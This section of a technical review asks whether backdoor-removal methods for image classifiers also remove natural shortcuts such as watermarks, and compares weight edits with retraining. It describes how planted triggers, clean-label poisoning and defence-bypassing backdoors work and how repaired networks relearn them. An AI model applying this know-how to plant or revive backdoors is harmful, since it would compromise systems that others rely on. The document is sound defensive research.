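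## Do backdoor-removal methods work on natural shortcuts?

Soft pruning assumes that a shortcut sits in parts of the network that clean images barely use. Security researchers were already using this idea to remove backdoors in 2018, and they have published many removal methods since. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) describes a trigger as a spurious feature that an attacker ties to a class, which is close to the definition of a shortcut. If methods built for triggers also worked on watermarks and band-aids, engineers would have many ready-made repairs.

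### Planted triggers and natural artifacts

Both tie a visible pattern to a label, but they usually differ in other ways:

| | Planted trigger | Natural artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Who put it there | An attacker | Photographers, websites, clinics |
| Labels of the marked training images | Usually changed to the attacker's class | Correct |
| Other evidence in those images | Points to a different class | Points to the same class |
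| Overlap with ordinary features | Often small | Can be large |
| What the person repairing the network has | Clean images only | Marked images too, once someone has found the artifact |

The labels probably affect where the cue ends up in the network. If an attacker puts a sticker on a photograph of a dog and labels it "airplane", training favors a strong response to the sticker that stays separate from the response to dog features. When a watermark appears on a photograph correctly labeled "carton", the network's response to it is more likely to become entangled with its response to cardboard.

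Backdoors tend to differ from natural artifacts, but an attacker can copy every property of a natural artifact. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that without further assumptions about the training data, nobody can tell a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature. For example, 5% of the carton pictures in a training set might have a red stamp, either because a packaging firm stamped its own photographs or because an attacker added the stamps. If the files are identical in both cases, any program that examines only the files has to give the same answer for both.

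A backdoor detector must assume something about what distinguishes backdoors from other features. Khaddaj and colleagues explicitly assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They also identify the assumptions that earlier defences left unstated.

This is mostly good news for repairs, because it means a mark's origin doesn't matter in itself. A backdoor-removal method should work on a natural artifact that satisfies the method's assumption. The rest of this section covers what the main methods assume and whether natural cues meet those assumptions.

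### Pruning units that are quiet on clean images

The best-known method comes from Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*. They had in mind a user who pays another company to train a network and gets back one with a hidden rule. The user has some clean images but no example of the trigger. The method has four steps:

1. Run the clean images through the network and record the average activation of each unit in the last convolutional layer.
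2. Remove the unit with the lowest average and measure clean accuracy again.
3. Repeat until accuracy falls below a limit chosen in advance.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean images.

Liu and colleagues observed three phases of pruning. Pruning first removed units that responded to neither clean nor triggered images, which changed nothing. It then removed units that responded only to the trigger, and attack success collapsed, but only after 68% to 82% of the layer's units were gone. Finally, it removed units used to classify clean images, and accuracy fell. A user who doesn't know the trigger can't see when attack success collapses. Linhardt and colleagues faced this problem in choosing how strongly to prune.

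Pruning and fine-tuning compensate for each other's weaknesses. Pruning removes the quiet units, which fine-tuning on clean images would leave almost unchanged. Fine-tuning then recovers accuracy that the pruning cost. They tested the method on three networks:

| Task and trigger | Clean accuracy, before | Fine-pruned | Attack success, before | Pruned only | Fine-tuned only | Fine-pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
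| Faces, a pair of sunglasses | 97.8% | 97.8% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits, added noise | 99.0% | 98.8% | 77.0% | 13% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Traffic signs, a sticky note | 84.9% | 87.3% | 99.1% | 35% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

The "pruned only" figures were measured with clean accuracy allowed to fall by about four points. On traffic signs, an attack succeeds if it causes any wrong answer, rather than one particular class. This makes the attacker's task easier, so the traffic-sign figures aren't comparable with the others.

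The pruning depends on units that are dormant on clean images, and all three backdoors produced such units. Liu and colleagues also showed that an attacker can deliberately make a network handle clean and triggered images with the same units, and that pruning alone then fails. With natural artifacts, the same overlap can arise without anyone intending it.

### Pruning units that change most

Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019, tries to recover the trigger first. It models a trigger as a pattern $\delta$ and a mask $m$, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel:

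$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Where $m$ is 0 the image is unchanged, where it is 1 the pattern replaces the image, and where it is 0.5 the pattern appears as a translucent overlay. For each class, the method searches for the smallest mask that makes the classifier assign all clean images to that class. If most classes need a mask of about 60 pixels and one needs only 12, that class is probably the attacker's target, and its mask and pattern approximate the trigger.

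Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, describe the pruning step that follows. For each unit $n$ in a hidden layer, it compares the average activation on clean images, $\bar z^{\,n}_c$, with the average on images with the recovered trigger, $\bar z^{\,n}_b$. It then prunes units in decreasing order of

$$|\bar z^{\,n}_c-\bar z^{\,n}_b|$$

and stops when the trigger no longer works.

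Suppose a layer has three units. One responds only to Chinese characters, another to dark strokes of any kind, and the last to cardboard. These could be their average activations:

| What the unit responds to | Clean mean | Artifact mean | Change | Fine-pruning | Ranking by change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese characters | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.85 | Removed | Removed |
| Dark strokes | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 | Kept | Removed |
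| Cardboard | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | Kept | Kept |

Fine-pruning removes the character unit because clean images barely activate it. It stops before the stroke unit, which clean images activate strongly, because removing that unit would lower clean accuracy. Pruning units ranked by change also removes the character unit first. The mark still has an effect, so the method then removes the stroke unit, which the classifier also uses for clean images.

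Suppose the "carton" score is the sum of the three activations. Before any pruning, the mark raises the score from 1.85 to 3.5. After fine-pruning, it raises the score from 1.8 to 2.6, so about half of the shortcut remains. Pruning by ranked change removes the shortcut, leaving a score of 1.0 with or without the mark, but clean cartons lose 46% of their original score. If the characters and the useful strokes share a unit, fine-pruning keeps part of the shortcut, while pruning by change removes useful evidence along with it. Fine-tuning on clean images doesn't solve this, because the stroke unit helps classify clean boxes with printed labels, so training tends to keep its weights.

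The hard part of Neural Cleanse is searching for the trigger. Backdoor researchers normally have to do this search, but someone who has found a natural artifact, such as a watermark, and can paste it onto clean pictures already has the trigger and can skip the search.

In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025), Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues treat the change in each unit's activation when the trigger is added as an ideal measure of that unit's contribution to a backdoor. Defenders can't calculate this change because they don't have the trigger, so researchers have developed methods to approximate it from clean images. For a known artifact, calculating the change takes two passes through the network, one with the artifact and one without.

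The measure can miss a mark's effect, though, if it compares average activations. Suppose a mark raises a unit's activation by 0.5 on light backgrounds and lowers it by 0.5 on dark ones. If the two are equally common, the difference between the averages is zero and the unit looks unaffected. The version that Dunnett and colleagues describe averages the size of the change in each pair of images, which gives 0.5. Like AUC, both versions leave out the weights that follow the unit.

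Even with the right trigger, the units may not divide neatly into one set for the network's normal task and another for the backdoor. Dunnett and colleagues examined published measurements of this change in backdoored networks and point out that most filters react to the trigger at least a little, so they don't form two separate groups. They conclude that pruning may not be the most effective strategy. This casts doubt on the idea of separate units even for planted triggers, where it should fit best.

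### Pruning units that are fragile

In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) look for a different sign of a backdoor. They make the small weight changes that most increase a network's error on clean images. Dunnett and colleagues explain that these changes cause more errors in a backdoored network than in a clean one, and that the errors tend towards the attacker's class. Wu and Wang take this to mean that the changes act on the units that carry the backdoor.

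The method learns a number between 0 and 1 for each unit, chosen so that the network still classifies clean images correctly, both as it is and under the most harmful small changes to the network. It then removes the units with low numbers. It needs labelled clean images but not the backdoor trigger. A later study found that it stopped working on CIFAR-10 with fewer than 100 images.

A natural shortcut may or may not leave the same sign. The method relies on the attacker's class being unusually easy to reach, and a watermark that only adds some support to "carton" may not make that class stand out.

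### A test on normally trained networks

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) provide the most direct evidence in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*. They looked for natural backdoors, which are fixed changes to an image that make a network nobody has tampered with assign most images to one class, although a person would still recognise the original object. One pattern covers about 22 × 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the image. Pasting it onto every image in the ImageNet validation set made a downloaded VGG-16 assign 93.8% of them to the target class.

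They found these patterns by optimisation. The search adjusts the pattern to minimise

$$\text{error in reaching the target class}\;+\;\lambda k\left(\frac{\text{size of the change}}{\beta}\right)^{b}$$

where $\beta$ is the largest size allowed and $\lambda$, $k$ and $b$ are constants. With $b$ above 1, the penalty grows steeply once the change exceeds the limit. For small patches, the size is the number of altered pixels. For changes of colour or style, it is a distance between the representations that a separate network gives the two pictures.

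To test fine-pruning, they took 20 normally trained CIFAR-10 networks from two public collections, including VGG, ResNet and MobileNet designs. They pruned and fine-tuned each one, keeping the accuracy loss below 2%. Then they repeated the search on the repaired networks, once for small patches and once for style changes, and compared the success rates with those on the originals.

The success rates for patches did not change. Style changes became slightly less effective, with one larger drop in a VGG-19, but still worked well on almost all the networks. Tao and colleagues report similar results for adversarial neuron pruning and for another repair that retrains a network with guidance from a fine-tuned copy.

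Their explanation is that these methods remove abnormal behaviour without changing normal behaviour, while natural backdoors come from low-level features the network learned from ordinary data. In the three-unit example, the network would have a stroke unit but no character unit, so there would be no relevant quiet unit to prune.

Other experiments in the paper support this. One took patterns built to work on three CIFAR-10 networks at once and tested them on five others with different designs. Most reached success rates above 70%, compared with 10% by chance. Networks trained separately on the same images had therefore learned similar weaknesses, which suggests the data is the main cause.

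STRIP, another defence, blends each incoming picture with many clean ones. A planted trigger tends to force the same answer in every blend, which is how STRIP detects it. Against small natural triggers that work on all classes, STRIP caught at least 80% of the triggered pictures in only three of 20 ImageNet networks. It failed on all 20 when the trigger was a change of style. The features of the other pictures hid the natural patterns, as one would expect if both use the same features.

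This is strong evidence that fine-pruning doesn't make an ordinary network safe from an attacker who searches for weaknesses. It is weaker evidence about repairing a known watermark, partly because the search was run again after the repair. A repaired network could have stopped responding to the old pattern but still have others for the search to find, while an engineer with a watermark problem cares about one particular mark. Testing the old patterns on the repaired networks would have shown whether they still worked.

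The other reason is that a pattern found by optimisation needn't be a mark in the training images. Some of the 315 natural backdoors aren't shortcuts. The "composite" kind replaces half the image with part of another and succeeded almost 100% of the time, but half an airplane is reasonable evidence for "airplane". So the test shows that pruning quiet units leaves ordinary learned features in place. The carton watermark is a problem for fine-pruning only to the extent that the network represents it with such features.

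Neural Cleanse's search found 24 natural patterns with high success rates in the normally trained networks. These are false alarms if the aim is to decide whether a network has been attacked, and the argument of Khaddaj and colleagues explains why such alarms are hard to avoid. The patterns are possible leads for somebody looking for shortcuts, though a person may not be able to tell which artifact a pattern of coloured pixels corresponds to.

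The repair that did work used the patterns in training. Tao and colleagues generated new patterns as they retrained a network, pasted them onto images and kept the correct labels. This cut the success rate of patches on one network from 95.0% to 26.9% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.0 points. The success rate of style changes fell only from 89.9% to 73.3%. Training against style changes instead cut their success rate to 35.8% but left that of patches at 82.1%. Such a narrow repair suits an engineer with one known artifact, but it wouldn't help much with an artifact of another kind.

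### Recent results on planted backdoors

Iwahana and colleagues tested several methods on planted triggers, the problem pruning was designed for. They used ResNet-18 networks and six kinds of trigger, ranging from a small square to a slight warping of the whole image. Each method was given 5% of the training images, all clean. The table shows averages over the six triggers. The last two methods in the table are channel Lipschitzness pruning, which removes the units whose weights could amplify a change the most, and reconstructive neuron pruning, which makes a copy of the network forget its normal task and then learns which units to remove.

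| | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Attack success | Traffic sign accuracy | Attack success | TinyImageNet accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.7% | 99.7% | 94.2% | 99.0% | 62.2% | 99.8% |
| Fine-pruning | 93.5% | 19.6% | 94.8% | 65.4% | 58.5% | 33.4% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 89.9% | 49.3% | 84.2% | 59.4% | 36.9% | 80.9% |
| Channel Lipschitzness pruning | 75.7% | 29.3% | 80.8% | 52.0% | 52.6% | 1.8% |
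| Reconstructive neuron pruning | 93.6% | 62.7% | 87.6% | 14.5% | 53.8% | 11.2% |

These averages combine very different results for different triggers, most of them close to complete removal or no removal at all. On CIFAR-10, fine-pruning cut the success rate of four of the six triggers to about 2% or less, and of a fifth to 14%. The sixth, a small square known as BadNets, still worked 100% of the time. It also worked 100% of the time on traffic signs and 99.9% on TinyImageNet, a 200-class dataset of small photographs. This matters for natural artifacts because the small square is the trigger that most resembles a sticker or a coloured patch.

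The survey by Dunnett and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on a larger scale. In 122,236 experiments with sixteen methods, eight attacks and four network designs, performance varied considerably with the setting, and most newer methods were not substantially better overall than two of the earliest.

Iwahana and colleagues' own method estimates what the trigger does to the representation before the last layer. For each class $k$, it looks for the shortest vector $s_k$ that moves every clean image into that class:

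$$\min_{s_k}\;\tfrac12\lVert s_k\rVert^2\quad\text{so that}\quad (w_k-w_j)\cdot(\hat x_i+s_k)\ge 0\;\text{ for every image } i \text{ and other class } j$$

Here $\hat x_i$ is the representation of image $i$, and $w_k$ holds the last layer's weights for class $k$. The class with an unusually short vector is probably the attacker's target. The method then fine-tunes the network to give the correct label to both $\hat x_i$ and $\hat x_i+s_k$. This lowered average attack success to 2.4% on both CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, while accuracy fell by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on traffic signs. Fine-tuning worked better than using the estimated vector to choose units for pruning.

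If the artifact is known, an editor could measure its vector instead of estimating it, by averaging the differences between the representations of marked and clean copies. Fine-tuning with this vector would be much like the version of Class Artifact Compensation in which Anders and colleagues retrained the model.

The step that identifies the attacker's class is less likely to carry over to natural shortcuts. It measures how many standard deviations each class's vector length lies below the average. On TinyImageNet, the attacked class was 4.2 to 6.9 standard deviations below, while the lowest class in an untouched network was 2.5 below. On CIFAR-10, the attacked class was 2.4 to 2.9 below, and the lowest class in an untouched network was 1.5 below. If the untouched networks contained shortcuts, none made a class as easy to reach as a planted trigger does. These figures don't show how a network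 with a known natural artifact would score.

### Triggers with correct labels

Clean-label backdoors are the planted shortcuts that most resemble natural artifacts. The attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class and doesn't change their labels. A marked image labeled "carton" still shows a carton, so checking the labels won't reveal the attack.

*Temporal Poisoning* (Riaño, Picek and colleagues, 2026) tested backdoor attacks on spiking networks, whose units send brief pulses over time instead of a single activation per image. The inputs came from cameras that record changes in brightness as a stream of events, and the trigger altered only the timing of the events. In five of six combinations of dataset and network, at least one version of the trigger made the network classify every test recording from the other classes as the target class. For two of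 the three datasets, the attacker had altered only 10% of the target class's training recordings. Networks trained on clean data almost never responded to the trigger this way, so the attacked networks had learned the response from the altered recordings.

The result suggests that a network can learn to rely heavily on a cue even when the training labels are correct. Here the cue always appeared alongside real evidence in training, but it still came to determine the predictions completely. However, spiking networks and event cameras differ greatly from ResNet-50 and photographs, and some of the networks lost a good deal of clean accuracy, which a natural artifact wouldn't normally cause.

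Correct labels should also make a trigger harder to prune. The network doesn't need to separate the trigger from the real features of its class, so both can end up in the same units, as strokes and characters did in the three-unit example. Riaño and colleagues found that defences that compare representations detected the altered recordings only in some settings. This is consistent with triggers sharing units with real features, but the result is about detection rather than pruning, and only in spiking networks.

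### How fine-tuning can bring the rule back

A repaired network can have a low attack success rate and still retain some of what it used to recognise the trigger. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) took networks from which existing methods had apparently removed a backdoor and fine-tuned them again with a very small number of triggered images, and the networks quickly relearned the backdoor.

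The three-unit example shows how this can happen after pruning. Fine-pruning removed the character unit and reduced the mark's effect on the "carton" score from 1.65 to 0.8. The remaining effect comes entirely through the stroke unit. If later training doubles the weight on that unit, the effect rises to 1.6, close to its original value, even with the character unit still pruned.

To revive a backdoor, an attacker has to get new triggered images into the later training data, but a natural shortcut can return without an attacker. For example, someone who repairs a carton classifier and updates it a year later with new pictures from the web will probably collect more watermarked cartons, and the watermark will again predict the label.

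Experiments by Tao and colleagues show that networks trained on the same data can develop the same weaknesses. They retrained a ResNet-18 from scratch several times on CIFAR-10, changing a setting such as the batch size, learning rate or optimiser each time. Patterns built on earlier networks still worked at least about half the time. None of these runs started from a repaired network, but they suggest that training on the same data tends to restore what a repair has removed.

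An engineer can recheck the repair after every update, using the same marked images used to measure it the first time. Pasting the artifact onto images of other classes in the new training data also helps. Yang and colleagues' rewriting method, which they used against both backdoors and spurious cues, needs the same check because later training can still change the weights altered by a rank-one edit.

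## Do the edits hold when the images change, and does retraining do better?

Rechecking a repair with the same marked images used in the first check doesn't test it on photographs that are blurrier, darker or in another style. Two problems can appear on such photographs, together or separately. The edited network may have become worse at ordinary classification, so that it recognises a blurry dog less often than before. The repair itself may also fail, so that a watermark that no longer causes errors in sharp photographs causes them again in blurry ones.

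### Two penalties

Brown and colleagues measured whether the edits hold when the images change and whether retraining does better. Let $D_{\text{orig}}$ be the ImageNet validation set and $D_{\text{edit}}$ a set of images that the edit should help the model classify, such as vehicles on snowy roads. A tilde marks the same images after a change such as blur.

$$\text{original-task penalty} = \text{Acc}(f_{\text{edited}},\tilde D_{\text{orig}})-\text{Acc}(f_{\text{orig}},\tilde D_{\text{orig}})$$

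$$\text{editing-task penalty} = \text{Acc}(f_{\text{edited}},\tilde D_{\text{edit}})-\text{Acc}(f_{\text{edited}},D_{\text{edit}})$$

A negative number means a loss. The original-task penalty compares two networks on the same blurry images. The editing-task penalty compares one network on blurry and sharp images. It is a poor test of the repair because nearly every network loses accuracy on blurry images.

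Suppose the original network recognises 40% of sharp snowy vehicles and the edited one 70%, and that blur lowers these figures to 25% and 50%. The edited network is still 25 points ahead on the blurry images, so most of its 30-point gain survived. Yet the editing-task penalty is −20 points, which makes it look as if two thirds of the gain had gone. Subtracting the original network's accuracy on the blurry images from the edited network's would measure the surviving gain directly.

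Brown and colleagues edited a VGG-16 and a vision transformer, both trained on ImageNet. They tested the edits on the snowy vehicles of Santurkar and colleagues and on 136 synthetic tasks made from 17 concepts and 8 styles. They corrupted the test images in 19 ways, including blur and weather effects, at five strengths each. For later tests on CLIP, they added ImageNet-R, a set of paintings and drawings of ImageNet classes.

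Every editing method tested had negative penalties. On the edited tasks, rewriting lost the least, fine-tuning all layers up to a chosen one lost more, and fine-tuning all layers from a chosen one onwards lost the most. The paper's own simpler rank-one edit, which drops the $C^{-1}$ calculation, did badly on this measure in both networks. The calculation may therefore matter more for how well an edit carries over than for whether it works on the images it was made for.

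On ordinary ImageNet images with corruption added, VGG-16 lost less accuracy after rewriting than after fine-tuning a single layer, at every corruption strength. The paper's conclusion describes this as a comparison with fine-tuning the whole network, but the plotted results are for one layer. The one-layer comparison is, if anything, more informative, because both methods change one layer and the difference therefore probably comes from rewriting's limit on the direction of the change.

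Brown and colleagues acknowledge that some of their editing images came from the same validation set that they corrupted for testing. The overlap was at most 1.04% of the set, and it would favour the edited networks, so it can't explain why they lost accuracy.

### Turning an edit down

Single-layer interpolation is their way to keep more of the original network's robustness. They fine-tune one layer, which changes its weights from $W$ to $W'$, and then use a mixture of the two:

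$$(1-\alpha)W+\alpha W' = W+\alpha(W'-W)$$

This is the original network at $\alpha=0$ and the edited one at $\alpha=1$. If the edit is a rewrite, $W'-W$ is the rank-one matrix $\Lambda(C^{-1}d)^T$, so $\alpha$ scales the correction. In the earlier two-channel example, the full edit changed the watermark's output from $(1,1)$ to $(1,0)$, but it also damaged the output for strokes on other surfaces, changing it from $(0,1)$ to $(0,0.1)$. With $\alpha=0.5$ the outputs are $(1,0.5)$ and $(0,0.55)$, so both the repair and the damage are halved.

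Accuracy doesn't have to follow this straight line, because an image changes class only when one score overtakes another. When Brown and colleagues varied $\alpha$ on the snowy vehicles, ImageNet accuracy generally fell as accuracy on snow rose, but a partly edited network was more accurate on both than a straight-line trade-off would give. This held for one-layer fine-tuning and for their rank-one edit.

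They also adapted a large CLIP model to handwritten digits, house numbers and estimating distances in street scenes. Accuracy on corrupted ImageNet pictures generally fell as $\alpha$ rose. In each task, adapting the right single layer kept more of that accuracy than fine-tuning the whole network. This was true at every value of $\alpha$ they measured for the distance task, but only near $\alpha=1$ for the two digit tasks. Adapting other layers did worse than fine-tuning the whole network.

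None of these edits removed an artifact. Making a snowy road count as a road is similar to removing one, since the network has to stop reacting to a texture. Teaching CLIP to read digits is closer to the opposite, because the network has to use evidence that it had handled poorly. I would therefore give the VGG-16 results more weight than the CLIP results.

### Vision transformers edited from one photograph

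In *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of editing methods, though again not on artifacts. Each edit started from one misclassified photograph and its correct label, such as a volleyball misclassified as a basketball. They collected 2,354 such photographs in 16 groups and added 860 generated oil paintings and 1,092 generated pictures under stage lighting.

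They scored each edit on three measures. Reliability is whether the network now classifies the photograph correctly. Generalisation is its accuracy on the other pictures in the same group. Locality is its accuracy on unrelated pictures, measured on 2,071 images that the original network found hard to classify. Most ImageNet validation images are easy and lie far from the boundary between classes, so an edit can damage the network without changing its answers on them. This is another reason to distrust a repair evaluated only by average clean accuracy. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) addresses the same problem for backdoors, and its experiments compare each repaired network with the same network before the repair.

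Most methods fixed the single photograph nearly every time, but none did very well on both generalisation and locality. LoRA, which limits the change to a low-rank matrix, preserved predictions on unrelated pictures, but its fixes carried over poorly to pictures similar to the edited one. ROME, a version of rewriting designed for language models, also showed little promise. It may have been at a disadvantage because it edited the last of the network's twelve blocks, whereas the same researchers found that fine-tuning worked best on the eighth to tenth.

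The paper's own method trains a second network to look at the failing photograph and choose which of the classifier's weights to change. This network learns from pictures with a patch of another image pasted on, and has to pick weights that can be adjusted to restore the answer for the unpatched picture, a task close to repairing an artifact. The method gave the best combination of generalisation and locality. Reducing the share of the classifier's weights it could change from 12.4% to 0.83% improved locality but reduced generalisation.

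These results support Brown and colleagues' finding that a restricted edit does less damage elsewhere, but they give less support to the idea that low-rank repairs generalize. This may be due to what the edits start from. A photograph and its label don't show what in the picture caused the error, whereas a marked image and its clean copy differ only in the mark.

### When removing one cue exposes another

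An edit aimed at one artifact leaves the network's other shortcuts in place. Li and colleagues found that suppressing one shortcut can make a network rely more on others and so worsen some errors.

They built UrbanCars, a dataset for telling city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background and an object beside the car each match the label in 95% of the training images, so a truck usually stands on a field road near a cow or a horse. The figures below show how many percentage points accuracy falls when one or both cues point to the wrong class, compared with images mixed as in training. Group DRO is the worst-group training method of Sagawa and colleagues.

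| Training | Cues labelled | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Group DRO | Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |

Training against only the background shortcut more than doubled the loss from a misleading object, and training against the object shortcut doubled the loss from a misleading background.

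*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains this with a simple linear model. Each cue has a strength, and the classifier adds the strengths of the cues that point to the right class and subtracts the others. A picture is classified correctly if the total is above zero. Suppose the car body has strength 2, the background 3 and the object 2. A truck on a city street beside a cow scores $2-3+2=1$, which is right. Without the object cue it scores $2-3=-1$, which is wrong, because the cow had been offsetting the street. Removing the object cue also raises the score of a truck on the street beside a fire hydrant from $-3$ to $-1$, which is still wrong. So the worst case improves while one group of pictures gets worse.

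Li and colleagues found the same pattern. They ran four methods twice, each time with labels for only one of the two cues. In all eight runs, the gap for the unlabeled cue grew, but the gap when both cues were misleading shrank.

Alavi's theorem concerns retraining on images in which the cue varies at random, but it also applies to an ideal weight edit. In the logistic-regression version of the model, the best weights for the remaining cues are the same whether or not training has neutralised the object cue, so setting the object's weight to zero by hand gives exactly the retrained classifier. A perfect edit would therefore have the same side effect as retraining, and the more completely an edit removed the artifact, the more of its accidental help would be lost. In simulations, 35% of the predicted losses appeared when the cue was randomised in only half of the training images, and 98.4%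 appeared when it was randomised in all of them.

How large is the effect for the carton watermark? Li and colleagues found that their watermark lowered accuracy by 10.7 points on average across models (Bykov and colleagues cite the figure as 10.6), and by anything from 3.1 to 26.7 points for individual models. They then retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 with several kinds of altered training images:

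| Training images | Clean accuracy | Points lost with watermark | Points gained on cartons with watermark | Points lost with changed background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 76.39% | 25.40 | 30 | 5.19 |
| Watermarks pasted on | 76.32% | 5.78 | 14 | 5.34 |
| Textures changed | 75.94% | 25.93 | 36 | 5.66 |
| Backgrounds changed | 76.03% | 25.01 | 36 | 4.67 |
| All three, separate last layers | 76.25% | 6.18 | 10 | 3.82 |

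Pasting on watermarks recovered about 77% of the lost accuracy and barely changed the reliance on background. The rise from 30 to 36 points on cartons after the other two repairs amounts to three of the class's 50 test images. So the side effects were slight for this watermark, although they were large in UrbanCars, where two strong cues predicted the label 95% of the time.

The last row is Li and colleagues' own method. It trains a separate last layer for each kind of alteration, plus a small classifier that estimates which kind an incoming image shows, and weights the layers accordingly. Like an edit, it requires the types of shortcut to be known in advance. An engineer who repairs one artifact can at least rerun the tests for the other cues they know of. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that the usual evaluation confirms only that a model avoids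 the known shortcut, not that it now uses relevant features.

### Retraining on generated counterexamples

The watermark row is a strong result for retraining, and it needed only a mark that someone could paste. Many cues, such as the look of one hospital's slides, are harder to paste. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, use an image generator instead:

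1. Take a training image and have the generator change it, as little as possible, until the classifier changes its answer.
2. Show both versions to a teacher, who judges whether the feature that defines the class has really changed.
3. Add the new image to the training data with its true label.
4. Retrain the classifier and repeat.

A classifier for smiling faces may rely on a copyright tag. The generator may then change the prediction from "smiling" to "not smiling" by fading the tag and leaving the face alone. The teacher still labels the face as smiling, and the image goes back into training as a smiling face without a tag.

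They compared this with projection, the form of Class Artifact Compensation that needs no retraining, and with a related method that retrains the network while penalising its sensitivity to the artifact direction. They also tested group DRO and last-layer retraining on balanced groups, but not rewriting or pruning. The scores are averages over the four combinations of class and cue, so guessing gives 50%. Every column except the follicle one uses 1,000 images and a strong artificial correlation.

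| | Square brightness | Smiling, copyright tag | Blond hair, gender | Cancer, hospital | Follicle type, size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.1% | 51.3% | 72.7% | 55.3% | 65.9% |
| Last layer retrained | 52.1% | 53.0% | 77.5% | 71.9% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 61.3% | 56.3% | 73.0% | 72.6% | 79.2% |
| Projection | 78.6% | 65.9% | 74.4% | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| Penalty on the artifact direction | 78.6% | 68.7% | 74.5% | 81.3% | 79.8% |
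| Generated counterexamples | 94.5% | 79.6% | 79.1% | 78.7% | 83.9% |

Counterexamples did best on four of the five tasks. But projection, a pure weight edit, beat last-layer retraining on four tasks and group DRO on three, so whether retraining beat the edit depended on the method. On the copyright tag, the case most like a watermark, projection gained about 15 points while last-layer retraining gained less than two. With only 1,000 images and a 96% correlation, last-layer retraining had few examples of the rare combinations to learn from, and it improved with more data.

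The baselines had an advantage because Bender and colleagues gave them perfect labels for the cue. The counterexample method had a different advantage, because in most experiments its teacher was another network, trained on a version of the data without the artificial correlation. Anyone with such data could train the classifier on it directly. Bender and colleagues also tried a human teacher, with good results, but only on the simple squares and with a weaker correlation.

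The method also depends on the generator. When three others replaced the preferred one, the score on the cancer task stayed at 55.3% with one and fell to 48.4% and 50.8% with the other two. On the copyright tag task, one of the three matched the preferred generator. A teacher that gave random judgements ruined the classifier, so the judgements matter as much as the extra images.

Alavi's model gives an idea of how many wrong judgements retraining can tolerate. Let $p$ be the share of images in which the real evidence agrees with the label. If one shortcut remains uncovered, and it agrees with the label in a share $\rho$ of the images, the limit on the share of accepted images in which the object itself has changed is

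$$\delta^* = \frac{p-\rho}{2p-1}$$

With $p=0.95$ and $\rho=0.8$, the limit is 17%. If no shortcut remains, $\rho$ becomes 0.5 and the limit is 50%. Beyond the limit, the classifier fails on some group of images. An edit made from a pasted mark avoids this risk, because the person pasting the mark knows that the object hasn't changed.

### What each repair costs

| Repair | Images | Labels and judgements | Computation |
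|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | 1 to 20 marked images with clean copies, and many ordinary ones for $C$ | Labelled images for choosing the layer and when to stop | A short optimisation of one layer, often repeated for several layers and starting values |
| Projection | Images with and without the mark | Which images have the mark | One pass over the images and a fitted direction |
| Last-layer retraining with pasted marks | Training images of every class | Class labels | Training one layer on the whole set |
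| Generated counterexamples | 1,000 in the tests above, and a trained generator | A judgement on each generated image | Generating new images and retraining in every round |

Bender and colleagues give no running times, so the last entry can't be given in hours, but generating images with a diffusion model is much slower than classifying them. A single rewrite can take seconds, but retraining the last layer also takes little compute, which weakens the case for an edit when labelled images of every class are available. Retraining on clean images alone isn't a reliable alternative because Linhardt and colleagues found that it can leave the shortcut in place. The shortcut can return after either repair if later training data contains the mark.

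### The same mark in another form

The most useful test of an artifact repair would be to edit the network using one version of the watermark, then try it on versions with a different script, colour, position or size. Santurkar and colleagues came close by testing on unseen style pictures. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues also came close by varying the strength and position of logos, though they had trained their networks on every version. Bykov and colleagues checked their pruning only on Chinese characters.

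One can score each version $v$ of the mark by the share of lost accuracy that the edit recovers:

$$R_v = \frac{\text{Acc}(f_{\text{edited}},v)-\text{Acc}(f_{\text{orig}},v)}{\text{Acc}(f_{\text{orig}},\text{clean})-\text{Acc}(f_{\text{orig}},v)}$$

These invented results are for a network with 76% clean accuracy:

| Version of the mark | Original network | Edited network | $R_v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
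| White Chinese text, centre (used for the edit) | 50% | 72% | 85% |
| Red Chinese text, centre | 52% | 60% | 33% |
| Small Chinese text, corner | 70% | 71% | 17% |
| White Latin text, centre | 74% | 74% | 0% |

The red text is the serious failure, because the edited network still loses 16 points when it is present. The Latin text has the lowest score, but it did little harm before the edit, and leaving it alone may be right if classes such as "book jacket" depend on it.

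Retraining needs the same test, since a network trained on one pasted watermark may also fail on a red one. The rewrite can use a direction calculated from several versions of the watermark, and retraining can use images with several versions pasted on, as long as other versions are kept for testing. Four scripts, three colours, three sizes and three positions make 108 versions. Testing them all on 1,000 pictures means running each network on 108,000 images, a little over twice the size of ImageNet's validation set, and requires no training.
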